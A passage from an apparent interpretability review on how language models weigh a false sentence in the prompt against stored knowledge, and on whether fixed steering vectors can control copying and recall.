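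The study supports the third situation best, because only the instruction changed between the last two columns. It didn't vary the quality of the document, so that part of the framework rests on comparisons between earlier papers. Without a document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so following the false sentence often meant replacing one wrong answer with another. Models that didn't follow the sentence weren't always answering from memory, since DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of the cases in the second column.

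The study didn't look inside the models, but its results make their parts harder to label. A researcher who collected activations with the sentence alone would find hardly any cases in which GPT-5.5 relied on memory. With an instruction to use its own knowledge, the model would rely on memory for most of the same questions, and the features that best predicted its choice might represent the instruction. Heads whose influence reverses between prompts are further evidence that labels can depend on the prompt. A label that names the condition, such as "supports the stored answer after one false sentence", is clumsier but limited to what the experiment tested.

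### What fixed steering vectors can do

Hoang and colleagues suggest that fixed vectors may not be enough to control copying, binding and similar operations, and that an intervention may have to adapt to the prompt and the value involved. They infer this from the diffuse effects of pointer-like features on the logits and didn't test steering. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with SpARE offer some direct support, because making the same edit regardless of the current activations gave results close to those with no steering.

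But Farahani and colleagues' vector is the same for every question, and it can make a model copy whichever false answer the prompt contains. Zhou's vector for moving from the first fact to the second also worked on new lists, though not reliably in every model. These results are compatible with diffuse effects because later attention heads combine the vector with the prompt. One copying vector could raise the logit for *Berlin* on one prompt and for *Rome* on another. So diffuse effects rule out a fixed change to the logits, such as always raising the one for *Berlin*, but not a fixed vector that triggers an operation.

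SpARE also adapts modestly, changing how much of each feature it adds or removes but using the same features whatever the passage says. Only the strength of the steering seems to need adapting, and the model itself can find the word to copy.

Disabling an operation is probably easier than directing it. Removing the same nine features on every prompt eliminated most of Gemma's performance on the word-content task, although none of those features had to encode the right label. A vector can direct the operation only if it acts before the model loads the answer. In Gemma-3-4B, Zhou's vector worked at one block but not at the next, and Farahani and colleagues could not restore recall by intervening at the last token, where they believe the model had already incorporated the context.

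A fixed vector also can't supply a mapping that is missing from the prompt. If the prompt never stated that storpists are stopins, a copying vector would have nothing to copy, and a vector for "use the prompt" wouldn't determine which of several stated pairs to use. A vector for the answer *Berlin* would produce the desired word on the France prompt without any copying, but it would also push the model toward *Berlin* when the next document named a different city.
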